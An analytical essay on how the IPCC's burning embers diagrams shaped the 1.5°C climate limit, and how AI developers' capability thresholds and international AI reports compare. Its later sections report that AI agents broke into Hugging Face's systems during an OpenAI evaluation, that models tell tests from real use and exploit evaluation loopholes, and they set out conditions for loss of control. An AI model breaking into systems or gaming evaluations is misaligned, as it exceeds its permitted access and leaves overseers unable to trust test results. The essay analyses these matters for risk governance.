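|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5°C |
| 2 | 2.0°C |
| 5 | 1.5°C |

The bar turns red at a lower temperature only because researchers have examined more possible harms. The climate is the same in all three rows, and none of the studies is wrong.

The IPCC's rule is less crude. It requires harm to be widespread as well as severe, and new research can show that a danger was overstated. But since 2014 a high rating on one of the key-risk criteria has been enough for red, so a new study can add a reason for red more easily than it can remove all the existing ones. We should therefore expect some downward drift in the temperatures while a field of research is growing.

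Whether this counts as excessive caution depends on what the diagram is for. The first version could accurately summarize what researchers had documented by 2001 and still place the risks at too high a temperature. As a forecast of where serious harm begins, it was too high for singular events, and its authors could have allowed for harms that nobody had studied yet. The IPCC's method is closer to a summary, but governments choosing a temperature limit need a forecast.

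A government that uses the 2022 embers should consider later reports more likely to lower the temperatures at which risks increase than to raise them, especially in categories where research is still sparse. But it shouldn't lower every bar by a standard amount, because past changes ranged from almost nothing to several degrees, and two of them were increases.

### Proposals for the next assessment

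Marbaix and colleagues have published recommendations for the embers in the IPCC's next round of reports, its seventh, based on problems they met in compiling the earlier embers. They are researchers who make such diagrams, and their recommendations do not commit the IPCC to anything.

Most of them concern record-keeping. People preparing an ember would write a short description of the risk and a reason for every transition during the assessment, and store both with the numbers. They would also record, under a standard name, the temperature or other measure the ember uses. Marbaix and colleagues have built an online database with space for this information, where qualified researchers can add missing explanations for older embers.

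They also want the next reports to cover all regions, since the current regional embers cover only about half of the world, and to treat adaptation consistently. They suggest considering embers for harm from responses to climate change as well. Authors still have no agreed definition of a "high" level of adaptation. It can mean that people are well protected, or that they have made great efforts, and a poor country might make great efforts and remain badly exposed. If one report uses the first meaning and the next uses the second, the bars will move even though the risk has not changed.

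Marbaix and colleagues decided against shifting the transitions in the 2014 embers by 0.08°C to match the newer temperature record, because the correction is too small to matter and altered copies could confuse readers who had seen the originals. Zommers and colleagues add that future diagrams should stay comparable with earlier ones even as the methods become stricter.

These two aims conflict, because a stricter test can move a colour by itself, as it probably did for extreme weather in 2014. One solution would be to judge each ember under both the old and new tests whenever a test changes. The difference between the two results would be the effect of the new test, and the remaining change since the previous report would come from the evidence and the people who weighed it.

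## How the diagrams were used to argue for the 1.5°C limit

European governments chose a temperature limit of 2°C five years before the IPCC published its first burning embers diagram. As later diagrams placed the risks at lower temperatures, critics used them to argue that 2°C was too high. The United Nations began reviewing the question in 2013, and at the end of 2015 governments added 1.5°C to their goal.

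### The 2°C goal and its critics

Forster, in *1.5°C*, traces the 2°C figure to the economist William Nordhaus, who argued in the 1970s that warming above that level would take the world beyond anything a human civilisation had experienced. By 1990 scientists were also describing 2°C as the point where the risk of extensive damage would start to rise quickly. According to DeSmog (2022), a news site that covers climate politics, the European Union's environment ministers brought the figure into politics in June 1996, when they agreed that warming should not exceed 2°C above pre-industrial levels and that carbon dioxide should stay below 550 parts per million.

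The ministers' two numbers were not very consistent with each other. By the IPCC's 2001 estimates, warming could have reached 3.6°C even if governments had kept just within the concentration limit.

The diagram that Smith and colleagues published in 2009 gave critics of the 2°C limit new evidence. An environmental lawyer in the United States soon used it to argue against proposed climate laws that aimed to limit warming to between 2 and 3°C. He pointed out that 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures is only about 1.4°C above 1990 temperatures, and that the new diagram showed substantial risks in several categories at or near the temperatures of the time. He also credited the diagram to the IPCC, although governments had never approved it.

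He proposed cutting greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, rather than a 1.5°C limit. One estimate put the chance of passing 2°C at 7 per cent at that level, compared with 54 per cent at 450 parts per million. The diagram supported his claim that 2°C was risky, but it was his own judgement that a 54 per cent chance of passing it was reckless and a 7 per cent chance tolerable.

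In 2010 the member countries of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) adopted 2°C as their long-term goal at a conference in Cancún. The agreed text, included in the UNFCCC's *Relevant decisions of the COP and conclusions adopted by the subsidiary bodies* (2017), also commits them to consider strengthening that goal, "including in relation to a global average temperature rise of 1.5 °C", the limit small island states had campaigned for.

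### The review of 2013–15

The Cancún decision called for a review to start in 2013 and finish by 2015. Its purpose was to assess whether the 2°C limit was adequate for the convention's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, and whether countries were on course to stay within that limit. In 2012 governments added a "structured expert dialogue", a series of meetings at which their delegates could question scientists directly. Two facilitators ran it, one from the industrialised countries and one from the rest of the world.

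The dialogue had four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015. The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), written by the facilitators, counts 53 experts, 60 presentations and about 260 questions from delegates. Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC.

Delegates asked why the IPCC's embers showed the present risk to unique and threatened systems as only moderate when it was already high in many places. The experts answered that combining risks hides regional differences. They added that whether a given level of harm is "safe" depends on a value judgement, and that the present level of warming may be unsafe for a village already suffering severe damage.

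A figure in the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report connected the embers to climate policy more directly than anything before it. It sets the five bars beside two charts. The first plots warming against all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since industrialisation, and the two rise together in nearly a straight line. The second plots that total against the change in yearly greenhouse gas emissions by 2050.

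Stéphane Hallegatte, an IPCC author, explained to delegates how to use the figure, according to the UNFCCC's (2015) summary of the fourth session. A reader picks a level of risk on the bars, reads across to a temperature, and follows the charts to the emissions cuts it requires. For 2°C, yearly emissions in 2050 would have to be 40 to 70 per cent below those of 2010. A reader can also start from a planned cut and find the risk that would remain. Either way, the figure can help set a limit only once the reader has decided how much risk to accept.

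The 2014 embers showed high risk at 2°C for unique and threatened systems, extreme weather and the distribution of impacts, and moderate risk for global aggregate impacts and large-scale singular events.

Delegates also wanted to know what difference 1.5°C would make. Working Group II had rated its 102 key risks for the present, for 2030–2040, and for 2°C and 4°C late in the century, but not for 1.5°C. In December 2014 Katharine Mach of the IPCC used the ratings for 2030–2040 as a stand-in, because the world would be roughly 1.5°C warmer by then. She counted each step up the rating scale as one unit of risk and found that the risks were on average about half a unit higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C, or about one unit per degree of warming.

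The number came from the 102 key risks, not the five embers. The key risks were rated on a scale from very low to very high, so one unit on that scale isn't the same as a step between ember colours. Mach also warned that the two sets of ratings were not strictly comparable, because one described the 2030s and the other the last two decades of the century. Suppose a coastal city doubles its population between 2035 and 2090. Its flood risk could rise by a level even if the climate didn't change, and the calculation would count that rise as an effect of warming. Better sea walls would make the calculation understate the effect of warming.

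The facilitators' final report gives the half-unit figure in the main text but leaves the caveats to an annex, cited in a footnote. The estimate has held up better than its method gave reason to expect, since Marbaix and colleagues later found a similar rate from the embers of 2018 to 2022.

**What half a degree would save.** Hans-Otto Pörtner, another IPCC author, compared the two temperatures by describing the harms. The table combines his comparison with the facilitators' summary:

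| | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Land and freshwater species | Most can move fast enough to follow their climate | Some cannot |
| Coral reefs | Up to half may remain | Very high risk of mass bleaching |
| Long-term sea-level rise | May stay below 1 m | May exceed 1 m |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Some may remain | May be lost |
| Crops | Less capacity to increase production, some scope to adapt | High risk, some potential to adapt |

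Most rows include the word "may", and later work gave a worse outlook for at least one of them. In 2018, the IPCC projected that far fewer than half of the reefs would remain at 1.5°C.

### A defence line instead of a guardrail

The facilitators concluded that governments should stop treating 2°C as a "guardrail", meaning a limit below which everyone is safe. The world had warmed by 0.85°C, and many people already could not adapt to some of the damage. Some regions and ecosystems would face high risks even just above 1.5°C. The facilitators proposed treating 2°C as an upper limit, "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", and wrote that less warming would be preferable.

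They were more hesitant about 1.5°C. They called the science on it "less robust" than the science on 2°C and expected the discussion to continue as more findings came in. They could not say whether risk rose gradually between the two temperatures or in jumps, as some evidence from past climates suggested. They still advised governments to push the warming limit as low as possible, as a precaution.

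The 1.5°C limit also had drawbacks. It required the same technologies as the 2°C limit, but countries would have to deploy them faster and cut energy demand sooner. In the available scenarios, warming temporarily exceeded 1.5°C, and meeting the limit relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, for example by growing energy crops, burning them and storing the carbon underground. These crops could compete with food for land. The IPCC's experts also noted that some of the policies could hold back efforts to reduce poverty.

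Governments disagreed about how to use these findings. In *2013-2015 review*, Chiew reported from the June 2015 talks in Bonn that some countries had cautioned against picking and choosing among the findings. TWN, the advocacy network that published her report, also recorded that China and Saudi Arabia had questioned the push for a substantive rather than procedural decision.

### The Paris goal and the report that came after it

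In December 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Its goal is to hold warming to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. At the same conference, governments closed the review with a decision that uses almost the same words.

That decision also encouraged scientists to fill gaps in the research, including on scenarios that keep warming below 1.5°C and their regional and local effects. Governments had therefore adopted the 1.5°C figure while acknowledging, in the same document, that they knew too little about it. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) explains that the UNFCCC asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C alongside the agreement. The IPCC published it in 2018.

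Setting the goal before the detailed assessment is easier to defend than it seems. The evidence in 2015 was good enough to show that 2°C was not safe and that less warming would do less harm. The questions of how much less harm, and what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C, could wait a few years. The drawback was that governments had already made 1.5°C part of the goal by 2018, so that year's report could inform how hard they tried to meet it but had little chance of changing the number.

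The 2018 embers directly showed how risks differ between 1.5 and 2°C, which Mach had only been able to estimate using a stand-in. Over that half degree, the risk to unique and threatened systems rose from high to very high, and the risk from the distribution of impacts rose from moderate to high. Two of the five bars therefore rose by a full level, whereas the 2014 calculation had found an average rise of half a level.

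Both of these transitions start at 1.5°C and end at 2°C, the two temperatures governments had asked about, which may partly reflect the question. If most new studies compare 1.5°C with 2°C, a panel can see that the risk differs between them but has little evidence about where in that range it changes, or whether the change began below 1.5°C. In the 2022 report, the transition to very high risk for unique and threatened systems starts at 1.2°C. This is below the Paris limit, so the ember no longer makes 1.5°C look like the last temperature before the risk gets worse.

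### Why the bars don't contain a limit

The colours in an ember change continuously, so no temperature on it is a natural place to stop. To get from the bars to a limit, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and in which categories. The table applies five possible rules to the 2022 embers:

| Rule a government might adopt | Limit that follows |
|---|---|
| No category may start to become high risk | 0.7°C |
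| No category may start to become very high risk | 1.2°C |
| No category may get more than halfway from high to very high | 1.5°C |
| No category may complete the change to very high | Just under 2°C |
| Global aggregate impacts may not start to become very high, whatever happens in the other categories | 2.5°C |

All five rules use the same diagram, and a reader could accept every colour in it and still defend any of these limits. The world passed 0.7°C in the 1990s and has since passed 1.2°C, so a government that preferred the stricter rules would have to plan to cool the planet. The rule that gives 1.5°C is no more scientific than the others. Governments in 2015 had only the older embers, and nobody has shown that they reasoned this way. A company that sets a fixed threshold for its AI models' abilities also needs a rule for choosing it.

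In principle, countries could set a temperature limit at the point where avoiding another tenth of a degree would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Ottmar Edenhofer, who presented the IPCC's work on mitigation, told delegates that current knowledge could not determine the best balance between cutting emissions, adapting and accepting the remaining damage. The diagrams' risk levels would also be hard to use in such a calculation because they are not amounts of money.

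The choice of limit also depends on whose losses count. Petra Tschakert, an IPCC author who presented the evidence on livelihoods, said that the poor "are too poor to come up in the statistics". If a farmer who earns almost nothing loses everything, world economic output hardly changes. A government that judges by worldwide totals will therefore accept more warming than one that judges by the people who are worst off. Tschakert suggested asking when risks become unacceptable locally, but 195 countries would not all arrive at the same temperature that way.

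Several people contributed to the judgement of what level of warming was safe. The IPCC's experts mostly declined to, saying that it was a matter of values. But Chris Field, who presented alongside Mach, told delegates that there was value in precaution and in a more stringent target. This was advice about how to act under uncertainty, and someone who cared more about the cost of energy could reject it without disputing his evidence. The facilitators turned this advice into a recommendation. Governments then made the decision, and only they had the authority to accept a risk on behalf of their citizens.

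### Evidence or politics

The review's documents give some support to one account of the 1.5°C limit, that scientists showed 2°C to be dangerous and governments responded. In May 2015 the facilitators wrote of "keeping warming well below 2 °C", and seven months later the goal included the words "well below 2 °C". The decision also mentions the facilitators' ten key messages. The resistance from China and Saudi Arabia also supports this account, since governments have little reason to fight over findings they expect everyone to ignore.

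The other account is that politicians chose the number and scientists then studied it. Cointe and Guillemot (2023), in *A history of the 1.5°C target*, conclude that the target began with a political impetus in the UN negotiations, and that the IPCC endorsed it by producing the 2018 report. The dates support this account, since governments wrote 1.5°C into the review's mandate in 2010, four years before the embers that the review used. The experts compared 2°C only with 1.5°C, the one alternative that governments had named, and they still called the evidence on 1.5°C weaker.

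The two accounts explain different parts of the goal. The evidence did most to discredit 2°C as a safe level, and probably helped to produce the words "well below". It doesn't explain why the lower number was 1.5°C rather than 1.4°C or 1.7°C, because nothing in the 2014 embers changes at 1.5°C, and that number came from the countries that had demanded it.

The evidence still affected whether those countries succeeded. If the review had found hardly any difference between 1.5 and 2°C, their opponents would have had a strong argument for leaving the goal unchanged. Cointe and Guillemot describe climate science and climate politics as codependent, which fits what happened. Governments asked about 1.5°C, scientists reported what they could, and governments then adopted the figure and asked for more research. That research made 1.5°C the standard point of comparison, so it can look like a scientific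 finding even though scientists did not choose it.

The 2°C goal had a similar history. Its supporters could cite early scientific opinion, but ministers adopted it before anyone had drawn an ember.

### After the limit

On 2 September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Limiting Overshoot*, which concludes that warming will exceed 1.5°C within the next few years. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade magazine, gives the report's main figures: long-term warming is now 1.4°C, it would peak at about 1.8°C in the best case, and current policies could lead to roughly 2.6°C. UNEP wants countries to bring the temperature back down after the peak, ideally to below 1.5°C by the end of the century.

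Common Dreams' *With Planet Set to Overshoot 1.5°C Threshold, Emissions Must Still Be Cut* calls this the first report to establish that the world will overshoot 1.5°C. But UNEP had already said in November 2025 that the world would exceed the limit at least temporarily, according to Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says* (2025).

A single hot year does not count as a breach of the 1.5°C limit. The Met Office notes that the Paris Agreement doesn't formally define how to measure 1.5°C, and that climate scientists would normally use an average over a longer period. People will therefore probably dispute exactly when the world crosses the limit, although crossing it two years earlier or later would make little difference to the harm.

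Common Dreams reports that the best case, a peak of 1.8°C, would require cutting fossil fuel emissions by 55 per cent by 2035 and almost eliminating them by mid-century. According to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, countries' latest pledges imply only a 12 per cent cut in global emissions between 2019 and 2035. Joeri Rogelj, a lead author of the UNEP report, estimates that every five years of delay adds at least a tenth of a degree to the peak.

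UNEP has kept 1.5°C as the goal. Its director, Inger Andersen, told reporters that the world now has to approach it "from above", according to the US broadcaster PBS. Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026) quotes UNEP as calling it the "central benchmark for climate ambition". Critics worry about the effect of announcing that the world will miss the goal. *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), from the research institute Climate Analytics, objects that UNEP hardly mentions phasing out fossil fuels.

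A pass-or-fail limit can't distinguish between the futures that are still possible, because the world fails it at 1.8°C and at 2.6°C alike. The embers do distinguish them. These are the readings for four of the 2022 bars:

| Reason for concern | At 1.8°C | At 2.6°C |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Most of the way from high to very high | Very high |
| Extreme weather events | Less than halfway from high to very high | More than halfway from high to very high |
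| Distribution of impacts | Not yet fully high | High or above |
| Global aggregate impacts | Less than halfway from moderate to high | High, and starting to become very high |

The difference between the two columns is the harm that governments can still prevent, and it is larger than the difference between 1.5 and 1.8°C. The embers diagrams have never shown a sudden jump in risk at 1.5°C. Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist who did not work on the UNEP report, told PBS that 1.5°C was not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree still matters.

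The bars are less useful for the second half of UNEP's plan, the return to 1.5°C, because they don't cover falling temperatures. According to the passages that Common Dreams quotes, removing carbon dioxide is unlikely to cool the planet by more than a few tenths of a degree this century, even if the technology grows quickly. A peak of 1.8°C is therefore near the limit of what countries could hope to reverse by 2100, and 2.6°C is far beyond it.

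How long warming stays above the limit also matters. Down To Earth describes research in which emissions up to 2050 under current policies commit the world to an extra 30 cm of sea-level rise by 2300. If those policies continue until 2090, the rise is 80 cm, about 60 cm of which could be avoided by deep cuts in emissions. Two futures that both peak at 1.8°C would have the same colours on the embers, even if one stayed above 1.5°C for 20 years and the other for 80. A government deciding how high to build a sea wall would need to know which to expect.

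## Thresholds or gradations: how AI risk is reported now

Companies that build advanced AI mostly report risk by whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Governments treat 1.5°C of warming in much the same way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risks (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). In 2025, 12 companies published or updated policies for managing such risks, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

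### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI began with a graded scale. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own) as low, medium, high or critical. The company planned a scorecard with ratings before and after safeguards. After safeguards, a model would have to score medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and high or below for OpenAI to develop it further. OpenAI argued that tracking gradations of risk would help it get ahead of growing threats.

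In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower levels, "low" and "medium". Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that they had played no part in carrying out the work. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the change as streamlining to two thresholds, each tied to a commitment.

A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In AI research, one test for Critical is that a model produces a generation's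 worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

Placing a model on this scale takes judgement, as placing a transition on an ember does. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. It can check the results with slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

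Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified sufficient safeguards for a Critical model, so the framework called for a halt to further development until it had.

That clause became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but did not stop all development. The framework's halt applies to models that reach the threshold, and "cannot rule out" is a weaker finding. Although the threshold was sharply defined, the company still had to decide what to do about a model that might have crossed it. Later that month, Constantin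 (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was coming.

OpenAI has also added checks that depend on the stage of work rather than on a capability level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

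### Google's early warning and Anthropic's extra safeguards

Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert level below them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in March 2025, when Google tested how much its model Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview could help with serious cyberattacks. The concern was that the model could cut an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. It passed the alert level but not the critical level. Google said that a version released in the next few months might reach the critical level, so the company sped up its work on safeguards and began to put a response plan in place.

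Two months later, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4. The company had found substantially increased risk in some of the steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. It concluded that these findings did not amount to major new risks, but still applied its AI Safety Level 3 standards. These protect against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and against universal jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question).

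| Scheme | What the developer measures | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Whether a model greatly increases an existing route to severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, after internal advice | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Whether it opens a new route to severe harm | The same | Safeguards during development, or a halt |
| Google, 2025 | Whether it reaches an alert level, then a critical level | Google | Faster work on safeguards and a response plan at the alert |
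| Anthropic, 2025 | Whether dangerous abilities call for a higher safety standard | Anthropic | Protection against theft and jailbreaks |

In every row, the company that built the model also assesses it. Newman and colleagues find it "chilling" that Google alone chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond.

### Acting before there is evidence of harm

The IPCC leaves an ember white until researchers have attributed harm to climate change. These companies do nearly the opposite and add safeguards when tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra for that reason, not because somebody had used the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

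The difference is smaller higher up the bar, where the IPCC relies on projections too. But a projection estimates what will probably happen, whereas "cannot rule out" describes the limits of a test.

Each rule tends to err in one direction, by requiring safeguards either too early or too late. Suppose the sixth model a company releases is the first that could really help a novice make a weapon. The company's tests are imprecise, so it cannot rule out this ability from the fourth model on. The first attack that investigators can trace to a model comes after the eighth is released. If the company follows the precautionary rule, it puts safeguards on the fourth and fifth models, which don't need them. If it waits for attributed harm, it releases three dangerous models before it acts.

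Which mistake is worse depends on what each one costs. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the net loss from lacking them when the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, adding safeguards is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the loss is 19 times the cost, the company should act at any probability above 5 per cent. Just above that point, about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false, but the company should still act on all of them. If the loss and the cost were equal, it should act only when danger was more likely than not.

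This strongly favours precaution for a weapon that could kill thousands, because waiting for attribution would mean waiting for an attack. But false alarms have drawbacks. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, and people may stop listening after several alarms in a row.

"Cannot rule out" also doesn't state a probability, so an outsider can't tell whether the company thinks the chance is 5 per cent or 50. The phrase becomes easier to satisfy as tests get worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company that trusts its tests less can rule out less, so its reported risk could rise from one model to the next even if the models' abilities haven't changed.

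The climate rule has the opposite flaw, because a harm that nobody has studied stays white. A diagram of AI risk could combine both rules if it marked which colours were based on documented harm, which on test results, and which on an inability to rule a harm out. Without these marks, readers would mistake a colour assigned as a precaution for one based on evidence.

### How the international assessments sort the risks

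Two groups of experts now assess AI for governments, somewhat as the IPCC assesses climate change. Bengio and colleagues wrote the International AI Safety Report with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. The report makes no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly appointed the other group, a panel of 40 scientists and experts.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about: people misusing AI, for example in cyberattacks; AI malfunctioning, which includes escaping human control; and AI disrupting society as a whole, for example the labour market. Their summary separates risks that are already causing documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe. This grades the evidence rather than the level of risk. The report covers what AI can do in a separate chapter, so readers have to connect capabilities to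 risks themselves to work out how much more dangerous a more capable model would be.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. The report covers seven domains, from the economy to child safety, and the panel warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel writes in the summary that policymakers need evidence but may find it is too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio and colleagues describe the same dilemma and add that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

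In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined a single incident, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's announcement, names three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: it has a goal that they did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. The panel found all three in this incident. It separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, similar to how the dashed line on the 2022 embers separates observed impacts from future ones.

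Neither way of sorting matches a level of risk to a level of capability, as an ember would. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, comes closer with a coloured figure of risk rising with capability. Depending on how AI develops, there may be a long period of potentially catastrophic risk, or a severe threat to human survival may emerge suddenly. Grey and Segerie explain that the curves and colours are only illustrative. The figure shows what a graded diagram of AI risk could look like, but nobody has yet placed its transitions by assessing evidence.

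### What a threshold does well

A threshold settles in advance who has to do what. Once a model is rated High, OpenAI can't release it under its own policy without sufficient safeguards, whatever the commercial pressure. A reviewer can later ask whether the tests reached the score OpenAI had fixed beforehand, whether the advisory group found the safeguards sufficient, and whether management followed its advice. OpenAI has to prepare one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, so there should be documents to check.

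Thresholds also fit into law, because a regulator can require a company to act when a risk crosses one. It is harder to write a duty that grows gradually with the risk. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its safety practices line up with a California law on frontier AI and with the European Union's code of practice, and its own framework remains the basis for both.

However, the audit depends on clear definitions, and OpenAI's thresholds contain words such as "meaningful" and "many", which two auditors could read differently. The definitions have also changed. In 2023 a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". Since 2025 it has only needed to do so in many well-defended critical systems, which is easier to reach. In biology, OpenAI removed one of the ways a model could qualify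 as Critical, which was providing help that would let anyone create a known threat. Comparing a 2023 rating with a 2026 one therefore needs the same care as comparing red on the 2001 embers with red today.

OpenAI can also lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met these conditions.

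Newman and colleagues want governments, researchers and civil society groups to help set the thresholds as well as check them. They point out that food and medicine makers aren't the only judges of their own products' safety. Their proposal would improve the thresholds, which companies now set for themselves, but it would still use thresholds rather than gradations.

### What happens below the line

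OpenAI's 2023 scheme gave a medium cybersecurity rating to a model that, for example, made skilled attackers more than twice as efficient at key tasks. Today a model with that ability and no more has no rating and is classed only as "not High", the same as a model that is useless to attackers.

Many harms fall in this unlabelled zone. Bengio and colleagues describe people using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and criminals and state-linked groups using it in cyberattacks. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms too small for the framework. But a reader who sees only the threshold result can easily take "not High" to mean "safe", just as a reader of an ember diagram can take white to mean "no risk".

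OpenAI dropped the lower levels because they didn't require anyone to act. That is a good reason to cut them from an internal manual, but a poor one for leaving them out of a public report. A yellow ember doesn't require action either, but it shows readers that harm has begun and how much further up the bar the red starts.

Uncertainty in risk estimates is another reason to use gradations. Raman and colleagues call capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk". Other researchers have proposed setting thresholds by likelihood and impact instead. Raman and colleagues reply that, for rare catastrophes, such estimates may give only a very broad range rather than a clear line, so they recommend setting the threshold with a margin of safety. That is sensible, but the published threshold then doesn't show the range, which a transition on an ember is designed to do.

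Google's alert is a small step towards a graded report, since it distinguishes a model approaching the critical level from one that is far from it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, goes further in one respect by proposing a series of thresholds for the whole industry, based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor the model's reasoning and behaviour.

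Perplexity is a continuous scale, so it could show gradations as well as thresholds. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, lists serious problems with it. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains models make from reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, and the company has left open how anyone would enforce its proposed limits.

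### Objections to a graded scale

**Loss of control could happen suddenly.** Under the UN panel's three conditions, a model might have the ability and a bad goal for months but do no harm because its environment prevents it from escaping. One mistake in the security settings could then meet the third condition. A bar that reddens slowly would have suggested there was plenty of time.

An ember can represent a sudden change at an unknown point, because its gradient can also show uncertainty about where the change lies. The ember for large-scale singular events works partly in this way. The figure would have to explain this meaning beside the bar, and even then some readers would think the risk rises gradually. A threshold doesn't solve the problem, because if nobody knows where the danger starts, the line is also a guess, and it looks more certain than a gradient.

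The objection does expose a weakness in using capability as the only axis. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the live internet. That lowers the risk from a given model without changing what the model can do. Thresholds based on capability alone don't reflect this reduction either, which is one reason developers assess safeguards separately. An ember diagram would need a second bar to show it, like the bars for high adaptation.

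People get used to each new shade on a graded scale, so if every model is only slightly riskier than the last, they may never object. A threshold gives them an occasion to object, because a company's announcement that a model has crossed it makes news.

A fixed baseline partly remedies this drift. The IPCC measures warming against 1850–1900, so the baseline doesn't shift as the planet warms. OpenAI's test for biological weapons similarly compares models with the tools available in 2021. A graded report could show the colour for every earlier model next to the new one, so that readers could see ten small steps add up to one large change. This would keep the drift visible, but it can't make readers care about it. Crossing a threshold can also become routine once several models have crossed the same one without terrible consequences.

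A risk diagram without a threshold does not commit anyone to a limit. The burning embers did not include a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so governments had to make that judgement and set the climate limit themselves. If an AI company replaced its thresholds with coloured bars, it would give up its clearest promise. The public would get a better picture of the risk but would be less able to hold the company to account.

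A company can use both thresholds and gradations. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk levels and two thresholds, one for release and one for further development. The company later removed the lower levels because they were unused, not because they conflicted with the thresholds. It makes sense to keep the thresholds for decisions and publish the gradations around them.

### Harms that build up and events that happen once

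Gradations add less when a harm either happens or doesn't, as with a biological attack. Suppose a model creates a 2 per cent chance of an attack each year. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is then about 18 per cent, so researchers looking for damage after a decade would probably find none to attribute to the model. Under the IPCC's test for yellow, the bar would stay white until an attack happened. The precautionary rule and a firm threshold work better for this kind of harm, and a graded bar can only show how the estimated chance of an attack rises with the model's ability.

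Harm from fraud, by contrast, could build up gradually. Suppose each new model raises losses from fraud by 8 per cent. A threshold set at a 10 per cent rise from one model to the next would never be crossed, but after ten models the losses would have more than doubled. No single release would account for the increase, and a report on one model at a time would not show the total. Researchers could, however, measure the growing damage, so the IPCC's approach of detecting a change and then establishing its cause would suit this harm well.

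Current thresholds are largely designed for decisive events. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these criteria cover only dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. The criteria also make it hard for slow harms to qualify. OpenAI gave persuasion its own scale in 2023 but removed it from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, partly because it thinks many of the challenges persuasion poses need society-wide solutions.

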